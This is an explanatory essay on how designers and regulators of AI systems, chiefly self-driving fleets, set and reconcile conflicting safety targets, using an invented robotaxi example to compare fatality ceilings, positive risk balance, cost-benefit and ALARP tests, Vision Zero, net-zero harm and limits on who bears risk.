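# Whose Risk Tolerance an AI System Should Adopt When Safety Targets Conflict

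## What a safety target is and why an AI system needs one settled

A safety target is a level of harm, or a condition on harm, that a system must meet or that its makers intend it to meet. An AI system that can hurt people needs one because it constantly trades safety against other goods. A self-driving car, for instance, could nearly always be a little safer by going a little slower. People involved with such a system seldom want the same target. One accepts a death rate somewhat below that of human drivers, another accepts no deaths, and a third asks only that the system prevent more harm than it causes.

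Self-driving vehicles are the clearest case, since people can count both the deaths and the miles. Lundgren (2020), in *Safety requirements vs. crashing ethically*, argued that the safety requirement should take priority over how a car should crash when it must hit somebody, the question that has occupied much of the ethical debate. His reason was that the requirement decides whether the cars belong on the road, while crash choices come up in only a subset of accidents. Setting a target is harder for general-purpose AI, including large language models. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, observes that its developers often deliberately avoid naming a definite purpose for it, and without a purpose and a setting it is hard to say how likely harm is.

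### An invented robotaxi fleet

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a company's robotaxis drive 1 billion miles a year over 200 million trips. If humans drove those miles, 10 people would die each year, 2 of them pedestrians. The company can use one of its engineers' three designs or run no service.

| Design | Expected deaths a year | Pedestrians among them | Deaths per 100 million miles | Average trip |
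|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 0.6 | 20 minutes |
| B | 3 | 1 | 0.3 | 24 minutes |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 40 minutes |
| D (no service, humans drive) | 10 | 2 | 1.0 | – |

Five parties have each named the maximum number of deaths the fleet may cause in a year. The operator says 8, the riders 7, the regulator 4, a pedestrians' association 2 and the city 0.

### The terms

"Risk" has at least five technical meanings, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), and the standard one in many fields is an expectation value, the probability of a bad event times its severity. If severity means the number of people killed, a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing two people is a risk of 0.002 *expected deaths*. Design A's 6 expected deaths a year is also an average, and a particular year might bring 3 deaths or 10. If the deaths occur independently of one another, about 15% of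 years will bring more than 8. The operator therefore has to say whether its ceiling of 8 limits the average or each year's count. In this example, all five ceilings limit the average.

A *fatality rate* is the number of deaths divided by exposure. The human drivers in the example kill 1 person per 100 million miles, close to the older American figure of 1.09 that Lundgren quotes.

The regulator's "at most 4 expected deaths a year" would be a *safety target* if the company had to meet it. Targets can also take other forms. Vision Zero, Sweden's road-safety policy, aims for no deaths or serious injuries, and a "positive risk balance" requires only that a system cause less harm overall than what it replaces.

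A *risk tolerance* is the amount of risk that a person or body will accept for a given purpose, whereas a target applies to the system. The riders' 7 is what they will accept for a quick ride. NIST, the American standards institute, defines the term similarly in *Framing Risk* (2023), part of its framework for managing AI risk. It does not prescribe a tolerance, but tells organisations to define a reasonable one themselves where no guideline exists.

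*Risk attitude*, a separate concept, is how much someone will give up in expected results to avoid a spread of outcomes. *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (Thoma 2022) gives the example of a person who takes a certain £100 over an even chance of £300 or nothing. That person is risk-averse about money, giving up £50 of expected winnings to avoid the chance of ending with nothing. A risk-neutral person would take the gamble. Two regulators could both tolerate 4 expected deaths a year and still differ in risk attitude. Suppose one design kills about 4 people every year, while another kills nobody in most years but has a 1-in-100 chance each year of a shared software fault that kills 400. The expected deaths are equal, so a risk-neutral regulator would have no preference, but a risk-averse one would prefer the first design.

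*Ethical risk for AI* (2025) defines *stakeholders* as the people or groups who may affect an AI system or be affected by how others use it. This includes pedestrians who have never hailed a robotaxi.

An *objective function* is the quantity that engineers build or train a system to maximise or minimise, such as total travel time. Thoma notes that a self-driving car's objective function will cover several goals (arriving fast, using little fuel, avoiding accidents) and how to trade them off. If avoiding deaths is only one of those goals, a large enough saving in time can outweigh a death. A *constraint* is a limit that the system must respect however much it would gain by breaking it. Engineers can combine the two through constrained optimisation, as in "minimise travel time, with expected deaths never above 4". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggests that designers who write down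 "perform task X" often mean "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment".

### Why designers cannot leave the trade-off open

Human drivers have never had to agree on how much risk of death to accept to save time. Each driver decided alone, mostly without noticing, and hardly anyone controlled a large number of these choices at once, as the designers of a self-driving fleet do. Thoma adds that designers have time to reflect and must be explicit about their choices. The second claim is optimistic, because the machine will make some trade-off even if its designers never state one, and they can easily fail to.

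The reason lies in how optimisation works. As Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, set it out, the designer supplies a function G that gives every possible drive τ a score, and the algorithm searches for the policy π (the rule that picks actions) with the highest average score:

J(π) = E[G(τ)]

Everything that matters on a drive has to go into one number. In the simplest case for the invented fleet, the score is minus the minutes travelled, minus w times the deaths, where w is the number of minutes that count as much as one death. With one rider per trip, design B adds 800 million minutes of travel a year compared with A and avoids 3 deaths, so A scores highest if w is below about 4.4 million hours. Design C adds a further 3.2 billion minutes and avoids 2 more deaths, so it scores highest only if w is above about 27 million hours. Between those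 values, B scores highest. Every value of w therefore gives one design the highest score, except at the two boundaries, where two designs tie. Leaving deaths out of the score is the same as setting w to zero, which makes A the highest-scoring design.

The E in the formula also matters, because maximising an average means being risk-neutral about whatever G measures. The standard recipe therefore already includes a risk attitude, which Thoma says people do not often acknowledge. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) observes that AI agents in general will also have risk attitudes that determine what they do, so the question is how to design those attitudes.

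Since the trade-off is always in there, it should be possible to read it back out, and Knox and colleagues did so. They compared three drives: one that reaches its destination, one that crashes halfway, and one in which the car never leaves its parking place. Then they looked for the probability of success p at which driving and staying parked score the same:

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

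Suppose, with made-up scores, that success earns 1, staying parked 0 and a crash −9. Then p is 0.9, or nine good trips for each crash. If a trip is 10 km, the function gives a car that crashes every 95 km the same score as no car. A designer who chose −9 because it seemed like a big penalty has accepted that trade-off.

Knox and colleagues closely studied the functions published in ten research papers from 2017 to 2020, nine of which allowed the calculation. Seven of the nine gave the drive that crashes halfway a higher score than leaving the car parked. Even the most cautious function would have allowed a car to crash 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. These were research projects, one of them set in a racing video game, and the measure was collisions, so the result is not evidence about the robotaxis now on the road. One defence of lenient penalties is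 that a learning system that loses too much for each crash may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that designers can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves, though somebody still has to know that value.

Eight of the research teams described how they designed their function, and all eight had adjusted it by trial and error until the car's behaviour satisfied them. This process does not require anyone to choose a tolerance for crashes, but every function that allowed the calculation contained one.

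A threshold can hide a trade-off just as a weight can. Suppose the car brakes whenever its software puts the chance that a shape is a pedestrian above q. That threshold makes sense only if q times the harm of missing a pedestrian equals (1 − q) times the harm of a needless stop. A threshold of 1% therefore implies that missing a pedestrian is 99 times as bad as stopping for a shadow, and an engineer who picked 1% because the ride felt smooth has adopted that ratio. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes many disputes over risk assessment as disputes about this balance between false alarms and missed dangers. Nearly everybody prefers a false alarm when the danger is a fault in an aircraft engine, but people disagree about chemicals that may harm health.

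Training data can also set a safety target without a visible number. A car trained to imitate human drivers learns the gap they leave when passing a cyclist, and with it their trade-off between the cyclist's safety and their own hurry. Engineers can also infer the objective itself from demonstrations or from people's choices between pairs of drives. Knox and colleagues see no apparent way to evaluate an objective learned this way without already knowing the right one, although the parked-car comparison gives a partial check.

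An objective can also fail by leaving out something people value. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warns that an objective covering one aspect of the environment "may implicitly express indifference" to the others. If a car's reward function counts progress but not passenger comfort, the car may lurch. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a stronger result for a model in which a person values several attributes of the world, resources are limited, and the objective includes only some of those attributes. If the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the optimiser could score higher by shifting resources from it to an included attribute, so the optimisation would not have converged.

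This means that a fleet whose objective covered only riders' deaths and minutes would keep making pedestrians less safe to save riders time, until it could reduce pedestrians' safety no further. Real cars should fall well short of that, because no real system optimises to the limit and good brakes protect both riders and pedestrians. But a milder version, such as Design A, is quite plausible. Design A causes fewer deaths in total than human drivers do but kills more pedestrians.

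Multi-objective learning can keep goals separate at first, since the algorithm can prepare a set of policies and leave the weighting until afterwards. This postpones the choice of weights and may pass it to a different person, but as Knox and colleagues point out, somebody must often still make that choice before the system can carry out its task.

### What a resolution must answer

None of the four designs suits all five parties. Design A meets the ceilings of the operator and the riders. Design B also meets the regulator's. Design C also meets the ceiling set by the pedestrians' association, but its trips are twice as long as A's and it still breaches the city's limit of 0. Only Design D meets all five ceilings, because its fleet never runs and so kills nobody. That leaves the operator with no business and the riders with no ride, and 10 people die on the same miles, more than under any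 other design.

Resolving the conflict requires three decisions, in order. The first is what to count. The ceilings cover deaths the fleet causes but not deaths it prevents, which is why the deadliest option met all five. Counting accidents would also give different answers from counting deaths. Lundgren notes that roundabouts have more accidents than four-way crossings but fewer severe ones. The second decision is whose attitude to risk applies, that of the person in the car or that of a body responsible for all 200 million trips. The third is how to combine the ceilings. Using the strictest shuts the service down, while using the middle one, 4, allows B.

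Someone also needs the authority to decide. Habli treats acceptability as a social matter, always a question of "to whom and given what else", and wants the affected people or their trusted representatives to have a meaningful part in the decision. NIST observes that even a system's developer and the organisation deploying it can see its risks differently. Once made, the decision has to be encoded in the system as weights, limits, thresholds and data, and someone has to check that the encoding is correct. As of 2021, Knox and colleagues had found no research on how to measure whether a function that encodes such a decision conforms to its stakeholders' interests.

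## The main kinds of safety target and where they conflict

A safety target can cap the number of deaths, compare the system with what it replaces, put a price on each death avoided, forbid deaths altogether, or restrict who may bear the risk. Each has serious defenders, and they lead to different designs for the hypothetical fleet.

### A ceiling on the fatality rate

The simplest target is a maximum number of deaths per unit of exposure:

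deaths ÷ miles driven ≤ c

A regulator that allows the fleet 4 expected deaths in 1 billion miles has set c at 0.4 per 100 million miles. Designs B and C meet that ceiling, and an operator free to choose the quicker one would choose B. Governments set similar limits for whole countries, usually as counts. Sweden aimed to cut its road deaths to 220 by 2020, and recorded 223 in 2019. Britain's January 2026 strategy aims to cut the number of people killed or seriously injured by 65% from 2022–2024 levels by 2035, according to Road Safety GB's *Figures confirm fall in road deaths in 2025*.

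A ceiling is easy to understand, although proving that a fleet meets it takes a great many miles of driving. The number can also be arbitrary. A design that kills 4.1 people a year fails while one that kills 3.9 passes, even if the first saves riders a billion minutes. Defenders can reply that speed limits have the same sharp cutoff, and that fixing a limit in advance stops the operator from reopening the debate over acceptable risk after each death.

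The choice of denominator also matters. If the fleet doubled its driving, Design B would still kill 0.3 people per 100 million miles, but it would kill 6 people a year. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, prefers deaths per head of population to deaths per mile. Koopman expects cheap robotaxis to increase driving and perhaps draw passengers away from safer public transport. A per-mile ceiling would miss both effects. A per-head ceiling, however, counts the risk of extra trips but not their value to people who could not travel before.

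### Positive risk balance

A positive risk balance ties the limit to human drivers:

expected deaths with the system < expected deaths with human drivers on the same trips

The idea comes from the ethics commission that reported to Germany's transport ministry in 2017. The commission considered it unjustifiable to license automated vehicles unless they promised less harm than human driving. If they did, it would accept the risks that no technology could remove. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) reports that German carmakers have since made this standard their main guide to acceptable safety.

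Designs A, B and C all pass, since human drivers would kill 10 people on the same miles. An operator bound only by this test would choose A for its short trips. Many in the industry think that passing this test makes deployment a moral duty. Kalra and Groves (2017) popularised the view that cars 10% safer than human drivers should be deployed before better ones are ready.

A larger required margin changes the choice of design. If the fleet must be 10% safer than human drivers, it may cause up to 9 deaths, so A qualifies. Liu and colleagues found in 2018 that a quarter to a fifth of a human driver's risk might be tolerable, but that broad acceptance would require a hundredth. Only C meets the less strict of these standards, which allows 2 to 2.5 deaths. None of the three running designs meets the hundredfold standard, which allows 0.1. They also wouldn't match planes and trains, which carry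 about a twentieth of the risk of travelling by car.

The comparison also depends on which human drivers it uses. Koopman and Widen put the American rate at about one death per 74 million miles, or 1.35 per 100 million. The British rate was 0.46 per 100 million miles in the year to June 2025, according to the UK government's *Reported road casualties in Great Britain, provisional estimates*. Design A's rate of 0.6 is lower than the American average but higher than the British one. Within Pennsylvania, the death rate differs about fivefold between the safest and the most dangerous type of road. A new robotaxi on dry city streets can therefore easily beat an average that includes snow, drunk drivers and 12-year-old cars. Design A would fail the comparison if sober drivers in equally modern cars would have killed 5 people on the fleet's miles instead of 10. Britain has chosen a demanding benchmark,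 a "careful and competent" driver.

Koopman and Widen describe a less obvious way to pass, which they call a *risk subsidy*. Suppose every robotaxi has automatic emergency braking and most human-driven cars do not. The brakes might prevent enough deaths for the robotaxis to beat the average even though their software drives worse than a person would in the same car. Goodall (2023) estimated that early users of one automation feature had 11% more crashes with it on than with it off, though they still appeared much safer than the national fleet.

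A detailed baseline can correct for much of this. Koopman and Widen add that a margin of tenfold or more would make the smaller corrections unnecessary, though that is more than a positive balance strictly requires. The test is also limited because it measures only the total, which better data cannot fix.

### Cost-benefit analysis and ALARP

Cost-benefit analysis, unlike a ceiling or a risk balance, takes account of what a safer design would cost. It compares the cost of each death avoided with the *value of a statistical life*, the amount a society is taken to be willing to spend on small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death.

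The US Department of Transportation's *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* (2008) traces the department's value of a statistical life back to an initial $2.5 million in 1993. The department's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which it keeps up to date, gives $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Prices and real incomes account for the increase. A safety measure costing $12 million per death avoided would have failed a cost-benefit test at the 2021 value of $11.8 million but would pass now, even if attitudes to risk had not changed.

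The British figure is much lower. The Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, values a fatal injury at work at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices in its *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*. About three-quarters of that is the human cost and the rest is financial, such as lost output. Britain's value for road deaths has similar parts. Transport Scotland lists lost output, medical costs, and pain, grief and lost enjoyment of life, which analysts price by what people will pay to avoid them.

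In the invented fleet, greater safety means slower travel. Moving from A to B adds 800 million minutes of travel a year and avoids 3 deaths. At an assumed $20 an hour, the added time costs $267 million, or about $89 million per death avoided. Moving from B to C costs about $533 million per death avoided. Both figures are far above $14.2 million, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis favors A. It would favor B only if riders' time were worth less than about $3.20 an hour.

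The UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* defends the method for its consistency. If officials use one value everywhere, they will do more about neglected risks and stop spending where the benefits do not justify the costs. Without a common value, one department might spend $50 million to prevent a death while another refuses to spend $1 million.

Many people object that a life has no price. Defenders answer that the figure prices small changes in risk, which everyone trades for money and time, and that refusing to name a price only hides the one in use. This is a good answer when the people at risk are also the people who gain. In the fleet, however, the riders save the time, and half of the people Design A kills are pedestrians. The amount a rider would pay for a faster trip is little guide to the risk a pedestrian should accept. British practice also does not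 rely on the calculation alone. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* rejects fixed thresholds for the benefit-cost ratio and does not regard a ratio below one as automatically poor value.

British safety law weights the comparison towards safety. It requires employers and other duty-holders to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Court of Appeal explained the standard in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), which HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes. The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a precaution only if there is "a gross disproportion between them". As a formula, which appears in UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a pipeline trade association's copy of HSE's draft guidance, a precaution is not worth taking if

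costs ÷ benefits > disproportion factor

With a factor of 1, this is ordinary cost-benefit analysis. HSE gives no fixed rule for the factor in its guidance to inspectors, but reports rules of thumb that go back to a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. These set the factor at up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones, so cost receives less weight as the risk increases.

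Two regulators could apply the same ALARP test in good faith and choose different designs, because the result depends on the factor and on the value they use for an avoided death. At the American value, a factor of 2 justifies spending up to $28 million per death avoided, so the operator may keep Design A. A factor of 10 raises the limit to $142 million, so the operator must adopt B but need not adopt C. At the British value, with $1.30 to the pound, even a factor of 10 justifies only about $29 million, so the operator may still keep A.

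Critics can fairly say that "gross" leaves the operator too much room, though HSE's guidance narrows it somewhat. Duty-holders start from established good practice. They can't use a cost-benefit analysis to argue against that practice or as their whole argument, and they should show how their result changes with their assumptions. One advantage of ALARP over a fixed ceiling is that it requires more safety as safety becomes cheaper. If better sensors let Design B run only 1 minute slower than A, each death avoided would cost about $22 million, and even a disproportion factor of 2 would require B.

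### Vision Zero

Supporters of Vision Zero, the goal of no deaths or serious injuries on the roads, reject the idea that cost can justify leaving a death unprevented. Sweden's parliament adopted the policy unanimously in 1997, when much road planning relied on cost-benefit analysis and the standard explanation of crashes was driver error. Claes Tingvall, one of the policy's leading advocates, argued that planners must always take an opportunity to save lives unless a cheaper measure would save them equally well.

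Vision Zero is also a design method, in which those who build roads and vehicles must keep mistakes survivable because people will always make them. In 2011, work by Volvo Cars and the Swedish Transport Administration used this method to derive speed limits. It took 30 km/h as a safe speed for hitting a pedestrian, so a car that can shed 10 km/h by braking before impact can travel at 40 km/h where people walk. For roads with no central barrier, the limit was 80 km/h, because the best cars could shed 20 km/h by braking and protect their passengers in a crash with a 60 km/h change of velocity. Britain has adopted a similar approach, and the UK government's *Road Safety Strategy* says human error is inevitable, "but deaths and serious injury are not".

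The policy assumes that people will keep crashing and aims only to prevent deaths and serious injuries, so critics who see it as a quest for a life without risk misdescribe it. Ekelund (1999) objected that it would remove road risks that some people are willing to take. Morgan (2018) made nearly the opposite complaint, that it neglects the suffering and expense of minor injuries. Supporters can reasonably put deaths first, but they still need some way to count the lesser harms.

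Elvebakk (2005) and Allsop (2005) denied that road deaths are always unacceptable, arguing that society tolerates deaths from skiing and swimming because people choose those activities. The comparison is weak because most people have to travel on the roads as they are, and many victims were driving carefully when somebody else hit them. It is weakest for pedestrians, who don't choose a robotaxi's route or speed.

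Elvebakk later also accused the policy of paternalism. Alcohol interlocks, which stop a car from starting if the driver has been drinking, take away the choice to drive drunk, while a legal ban only punishes it. But drunk drivers kill other people, and preventing that is not paternalism. This answer does not cover seat-belt rules, which mainly protect the wearer, but that dispute matters little for how a robotaxi drives.

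The charge of injustice is stronger. Lee (2018) described how New York's police enforced the policy against delivery workers on electric bicycles, most of them immigrants, although these riders caused few injuries. In 2017 the police confiscated more than 900 of the bicycles and issued nearly 1,800 criminal summonses. Critics also complained that planners had not consulted the workers. Even a goal nobody could oppose can thus burden people who had no part in setting it, though the goal of zero deaths did not require treating the workers this way.

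The most important moral criticism is that eliminating road deaths could leave less money for preventing other deaths. Elvik argued in 1999 that the cost could be high enough to raise total mortality, but his calculation relied on the link between higher incomes and longer lives. That link is too uncertain to convert a regulation's cost into a number of deaths, partly because money spent on safety is also somebody's income. His simpler point still holds, because a city cannot spend the same money on both crash barriers and ambulances. Supporters reply that they do accept trade-offs, but as temporary compromises to remove as soon as possible. They compare road deaths to manslaughter, which no government tries to keep at an economically optimal level even though police budgets are limited.

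Other critics have questioned whether it is rational to pursue a goal that nobody expects to reach. Morgan estimated that 25–30% of fatal and serious crashes in Victoria, Australia, would remain even with widespread automatic braking, though he did not publish the detailed data. Long (2012), writing about "zero harm" in mining and construction, argued that impossible goals make workers cynical. Psychologists do find that harder goals increase effort only up to a point, after which people give up. But societies have usefully pursued equality and an end to slavery without knowing whether they would fully succeed, and nobody has shown that Vision Zero demoralises the people who work on it. Sweden's road death rate has fallen from about 17 per 100,000 inhabitants in the mid-1960s to about 2. The fall began decades before Sweden adopted Vision Zero in 1997, so it is better evidence that a country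 can get close to zero than that the policy caused the improvement.

The complaint that Vision Zero is imprecise is the hardest to dismiss. The goal sets a direction and an end point but no date, and officials have disagreed about who counts as a system designer. Swedish planners responded with interim targets such as the 220 deaths. Vision Zero therefore needs a ceiling to go with it, because if trade-offs are acceptable for now, someone still has to specify which ones.

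For the fleet, the natural reading is to choose the design with the fewest road deaths, which is Design C with 1, and keep improving it. This choice assumes that people will accept trips twice as long as Design A's. If more than about 22% of C's miles went back to human drivers at their usual death rate, there would be more road deaths than if everyone had used Design B. Anyone aiming to minimise deaths therefore has to consider the people who leave the service as well as those who stay.

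### Net-zero harm in its two readings

"Net-zero harm" can mean that a system prevents at least as much harm as it causes:

harm prevented − harm caused ≥ 0

It can also mean that the system causes no harm at all. A company could announce the goal in the first sense while the public understands it in the second.

On the first reading, all three designs pass. Design A has a net gain of 4 lives. Within one fleet, this reading gives almost the same result as a positive risk balance, but an offset could also come from outside the fleet, much as a company can balance its carbon emissions by paying for reductions abroad. Suppose a fourth design killed 12 people on the same miles. It would fail the risk balance by 2 lives, but it would pass the offset test if the operator also paid for hospital equipment that saved 5. The argument for offsets is that a life saved in a hospital is worth as much as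 one saved on the road.

Koopman and Widen object that the law gives nobody this kind of credit. Someone who saves 1,000 lives does not get "a coupon for one free homicide", and 40 years of perfect driving do not excuse a drunk driver who runs a red light. In their view, a fleet that halves deaths should still answer for negligent driving in a particular crash. They are right about guilt, but that does not settle whether the fleet should be on the road. A regulator can license a fleet because it reduces deaths overall and still hold the manufacturer liable for each negligent death. The German commission similarly used a net comparison to decide whether to license automated vehicles, but rejected offsetting one life against another in an unavoidable crash. It did leave some room to reduce the number of innocent people harmed.

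The second reading is close to the "zero harm" goals of mining and construction. A strict version for the fleet is "no deaths caused by the fleet", and only Design D meets it. This rule rests on the serious moral idea that a company is more responsible for the people it kills than for those it fails to save. Yet 10 people die under human drivers, 9 more than under Design C, and it would matter little to them that a human was driving. Vision Zero does not require this result, because its goal covers all road deaths, whoever was driving.

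Zero-harm goals also have a practical problem. Dekker (2017) argued that workers and managers have reason to hide injuries when their company rewards low accident figures. Similarly, a strict prohibition gives an operator reason to dispute whether its car caused a death. Koopman argues that safety figures should include crashes regardless of blame, and that the useful question is whether the car could reasonably have avoided them.

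### Limits on who bears the harm

Every test so far could pass a system that makes some people much less safe. Koopman imagines that every car in the United States becomes autonomous and road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000. All 10,000 victims are children on marked crossings in school zones, hit by speeding cars that have just run red lights. This is a net gain of 30,000 lives a year, yet Koopman expects the public would reject it, and for good reason. Human drivers today kill fewer than 10,000 pedestrians of all ages a year.

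He stresses that nothing so extreme is likely. In another of his examples, which is more realistic in form, affluent robotaxi riders face no risk of death, while the risk to pedestrians triples. American drivers killed about 7,500 pedestrians in 2022, so tripling that would give about 22,500 deaths, still well below 40,000. Everyone who dies is outside the car, and many could not afford a robotaxi ride.

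A limit on distribution rules out such results by applying the comparison to each group g separately:

expected deaths in group g with the system ≤ expected deaths in group g without it

A 2020 European Commission report on the ethics of automated vehicles recommended that no category of road user should face more harm, even if total harm falls, and that vehicles should adapt their behaviour to reduce existing inequalities. A government can also combine a target for how harm is distributed with one for the total. Britain's road strategy aims to cut the number of people killed or seriously injured by 65% overall and by 70% among children.

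Design A passes the net test but fails this one, because pedestrian deaths rise from 2 to 3 while everyone else's fall from 8 to 3. Designs B and C reduce both numbers, so both meet the limit, and B is the choice if trips should also be as short as possible.

How many lives the limit saves or loses depends on the alternatives. With B available, rejecting A saves 3 lives. If A and D were the only options, rejecting A would spare one pedestrian and lead to the deaths of five other people. Koopman replies that acceptance should start with a system that meets every limit, even if it saves somewhat fewer lives, and that engineers can then work on reducing deaths further. This is plausible as a forecast of public reaction, but public anger does not by itself show that it is wrong to save five people when one other person dies as a result. The better argument for the limit is that the extra pedestrian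 death comes from giving riders shorter trips, which do not benefit pedestrians.

Regulators must also decide which groups to count. If they divide people finely enough by age, street and time of day, almost any new system will make some group slightly worse off. Koopman's wording allows for this by forbidding only a "substantive" increase in risk to an "identifiable" group, but both terms still need to be defined.

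Koopman and Widen also have objections to relying on net deaths that don't concern distribution. They accept a positive risk balance as necessary but not sufficient. Deaths are too rare to measure in a fleet's early years, and one faulty software update could cause many crashes at once, which would make forecasts based on past miles unreliable. They also want automated cars to avoid negligent driving and follow the industry's safety standards. Koopman would make each requirement a separate limit that a system must meet. He opposes combining them into one weighted score because good performance on one concern could then offset poor performance on another, as if a car were allowed to run a certain number of red lights for each passenger it saves.

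Separate limits protect people whose interests might be outweighed in a weighted score. But someone still has to choose each limit, and a useful system may not be able to meet them all. For instance, only Design D meets all five parties' limits.

### Conflicts of level and conflicts of kind

Where a target leaves the operator a choice, the table assumes that it takes the shortest trips.

| Target | Test for the invented fleet | Design |
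|---|---|---|
| Fatality ceiling | At most 4 expected deaths | B |
| Positive risk balance | Fewer than 10 expected deaths | A |
| Cost-benefit analysis | Spend up to $14.2 million per death avoided | A |
| ALARP, factor of 10 | Spend up to $142 million per death avoided | B |
| Vision Zero, as a direction | Fewest deaths on the road | C |
| Net-zero harm, as an offset | Deaths prevented at least equal deaths caused | A |
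| Net-zero harm, as a prohibition | No deaths caused by the fleet | D |
| Limit on distribution | No more deaths among pedestrians or among others | B |

Some of these disagreements are about *level*. The operator's ceiling of 8 and the regulator's ceiling of 4 limit the same quantity in the same way, so the two can compromise on a number in between. If they settle on 6, the operator can run Design A. This compromise works because each party prefers 6 to the other's ceiling.

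A ceiling on deaths differs in kind from a prohibition on killing. Suppose the regulator will allow 4 deaths and the city holds that the fleet must never kill anyone. Setting the ceiling halfway, at 2, would force the operator to use Design C. Riders would spend 3.2 billion more minutes travelling each year than with Design B, yet the fleet would still kill people and the city would still consider the rule wrong.

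Other pairs of targets have no midpoint for different reasons. One party may want to spend up to $14.2 million per death avoided while another wants at most 4 deaths a year. A price and a quantity can't be averaged until someone works out the ceiling's *shadow price*, which is the cost of avoiding one more death at that limit. It is also hard to find a compromise between a party that cares only about total deaths and one that forbids any transfer of risk to pedestrians, because even a rise in pedestrian deaths from 2 to 2.5 would be a transfer.

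It is often unclear from the stated number which sort of conflict it is. A city that says 0 may want as few deaths as possible, in which case it would prefer C to D and could bargain over the level. If the city would choose D even knowing that 10 people will die on the same miles, it holds a prohibition. The pedestrians' association's aim is equally unclear. Its ceiling of 2 covers all deaths and rules out Design B, yet B kills only 1 pedestrian a year where human drivers would kill 2. If the association chose its number to protect pedestrians, B may already give it what it wants.

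## Finding out what the parties disagree about

The pedestrians' association could have several reasons for its ceiling of 2. It may think Design B will kill more people than the company predicts, or that minutes of a rider's time are worth almost nothing compared with a life. It may fear a single year in which a software fault kills hundreds of people. Or it may care mainly about people on foot. Each reason calls for a different response from someone trying to reach an agreement.

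### Four sources of disagreement

Some disagreements are about how dangerous the system is. Suppose the regulator and the association would both accept 4 actual deaths a year, but the association thinks company forecasts are usually half the true figure. It will then insist on a forecast of 2. The two bodies have the same risk tolerance and differ only in their beliefs about the forecast's accuracy, so evidence such as an independent audit of the forecast or several years of the fleet's record could resolve their disagreement.

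Beliefs about frontier AI are further apart and harder to test. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that expert forecasters put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% to 12%, while estimates from AI researchers and company chief executives range from 2% to 25%. There is no record of past AI catastrophes that could be used to narrow that range.

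People can also agree on every forecast and still value the results differently. Design B adds 4 minutes to the average trip compared with A and avoids 3 deaths a year. A regulator may think this is obviously worthwhile, but a rider with a tight schedule may disagree. More crash data won't help, because neither doubts the data, but argument or compensation might. At the $20 an hour assumed earlier, 4 minutes are worth about $1.33, so a rider who objects only to the lost time should accept B if the fare falls by more than that.

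Parties who agree on both the forecasts and the values can still differ in their attitudes to risk. For instance, a regulator might prefer a fleet that kills 5 people every year to the fleet in the earlier example, which has a 1-in-100 chance each year of killing 400. That regulator accepts one more expected death a year to avoid the chance of a disaster. Evidence cannot show that this is a mistake. Argument sometimes changes a person's attitude to risk, but engineers may have more success changing the gamble, such as by sending each software update to a few cars first.

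Finally, the parties may disagree about whose harm counts. If someone leaves out pedestrians, Design B avoids only 1 death a year compared with A, instead of 3. The same extra travel time then costs $267 million per death avoided instead of $89 million, and B looks too expensive. Arguing with people can persuade them to count those they had left out. Compensation is less promising, because an association that thinks nobody may trade a pedestrian's life for a rider's convenience will probably refuse the money. If the city's target of 0 is a prohibition on killing, perhaps nothing will change it.

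An interviewer can separate these possibilities by changing one thing at a time. Would the association accept Design B if it were sure the forecast of 3 was right? If not, would it accept B if exactly 3 people died every year, with no chance of a disaster? Would it accept B if all 3 were riders, or if the minutes saved went to ambulance patients? Real parties will often differ in several ways at once, which makes the interview more important, because impossibility results limit how well any rule can combine the views of people who differ in both beliefs and values.

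### Asking what death rate people accept

The most direct way to measure tolerance is to show people a death rate and ask whether they accept it. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) did this in Tianjin, China, for *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* Interviewers approached people in places such as parks, shopping malls and bus stations, and 499 gave usable answers. Of these, 239 were randomly assigned questions about human-driven traffic, and the other 260 answered the same questions about self-driving vehicles. Each person rated a series of death rates, from 1 death a year per 1,000 people down to 1 per 10 million, as "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept".

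For each death rate, the researchers calculated the share of people who chose either of the two "accept" answers that began with "easy" or "fully". They fitted a curve to these shares to find the death rate that a given share would accept. Half of the human-driving group accepted about 1 death a year per 480,000 people, while half of the self-driving group accepted only about 1 per 2 million. Averaged over acceptance levels from 30% to 80%, the first group's rate was 4.7 times the second's, which is the basis for the claim that self-driving cars must be four to five times as safe. No respondent named that multiple, and since each person saw only one version of the questionnaire, nobody could deliberately hold self-driving cars to a stricter standard.

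The answers about human drivers reveal a problem with the method. The World Health Organization's estimate of China's road death rate was about 90 times the rate that half of this group would accept, yet presumably nearly all of them used the roads. In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent suggest that people put up with more risk than they call acceptable because they need what vehicles provide. The questionnaire asked about deaths without saying what people would have to give up to avoid them, so its absolute figures reflect what people would like more than what they would tolerate. The survey's hundredfold standard for broad acceptance depends on such a figure. The ratio between the groups is more credible, because the same bias probably affected both.

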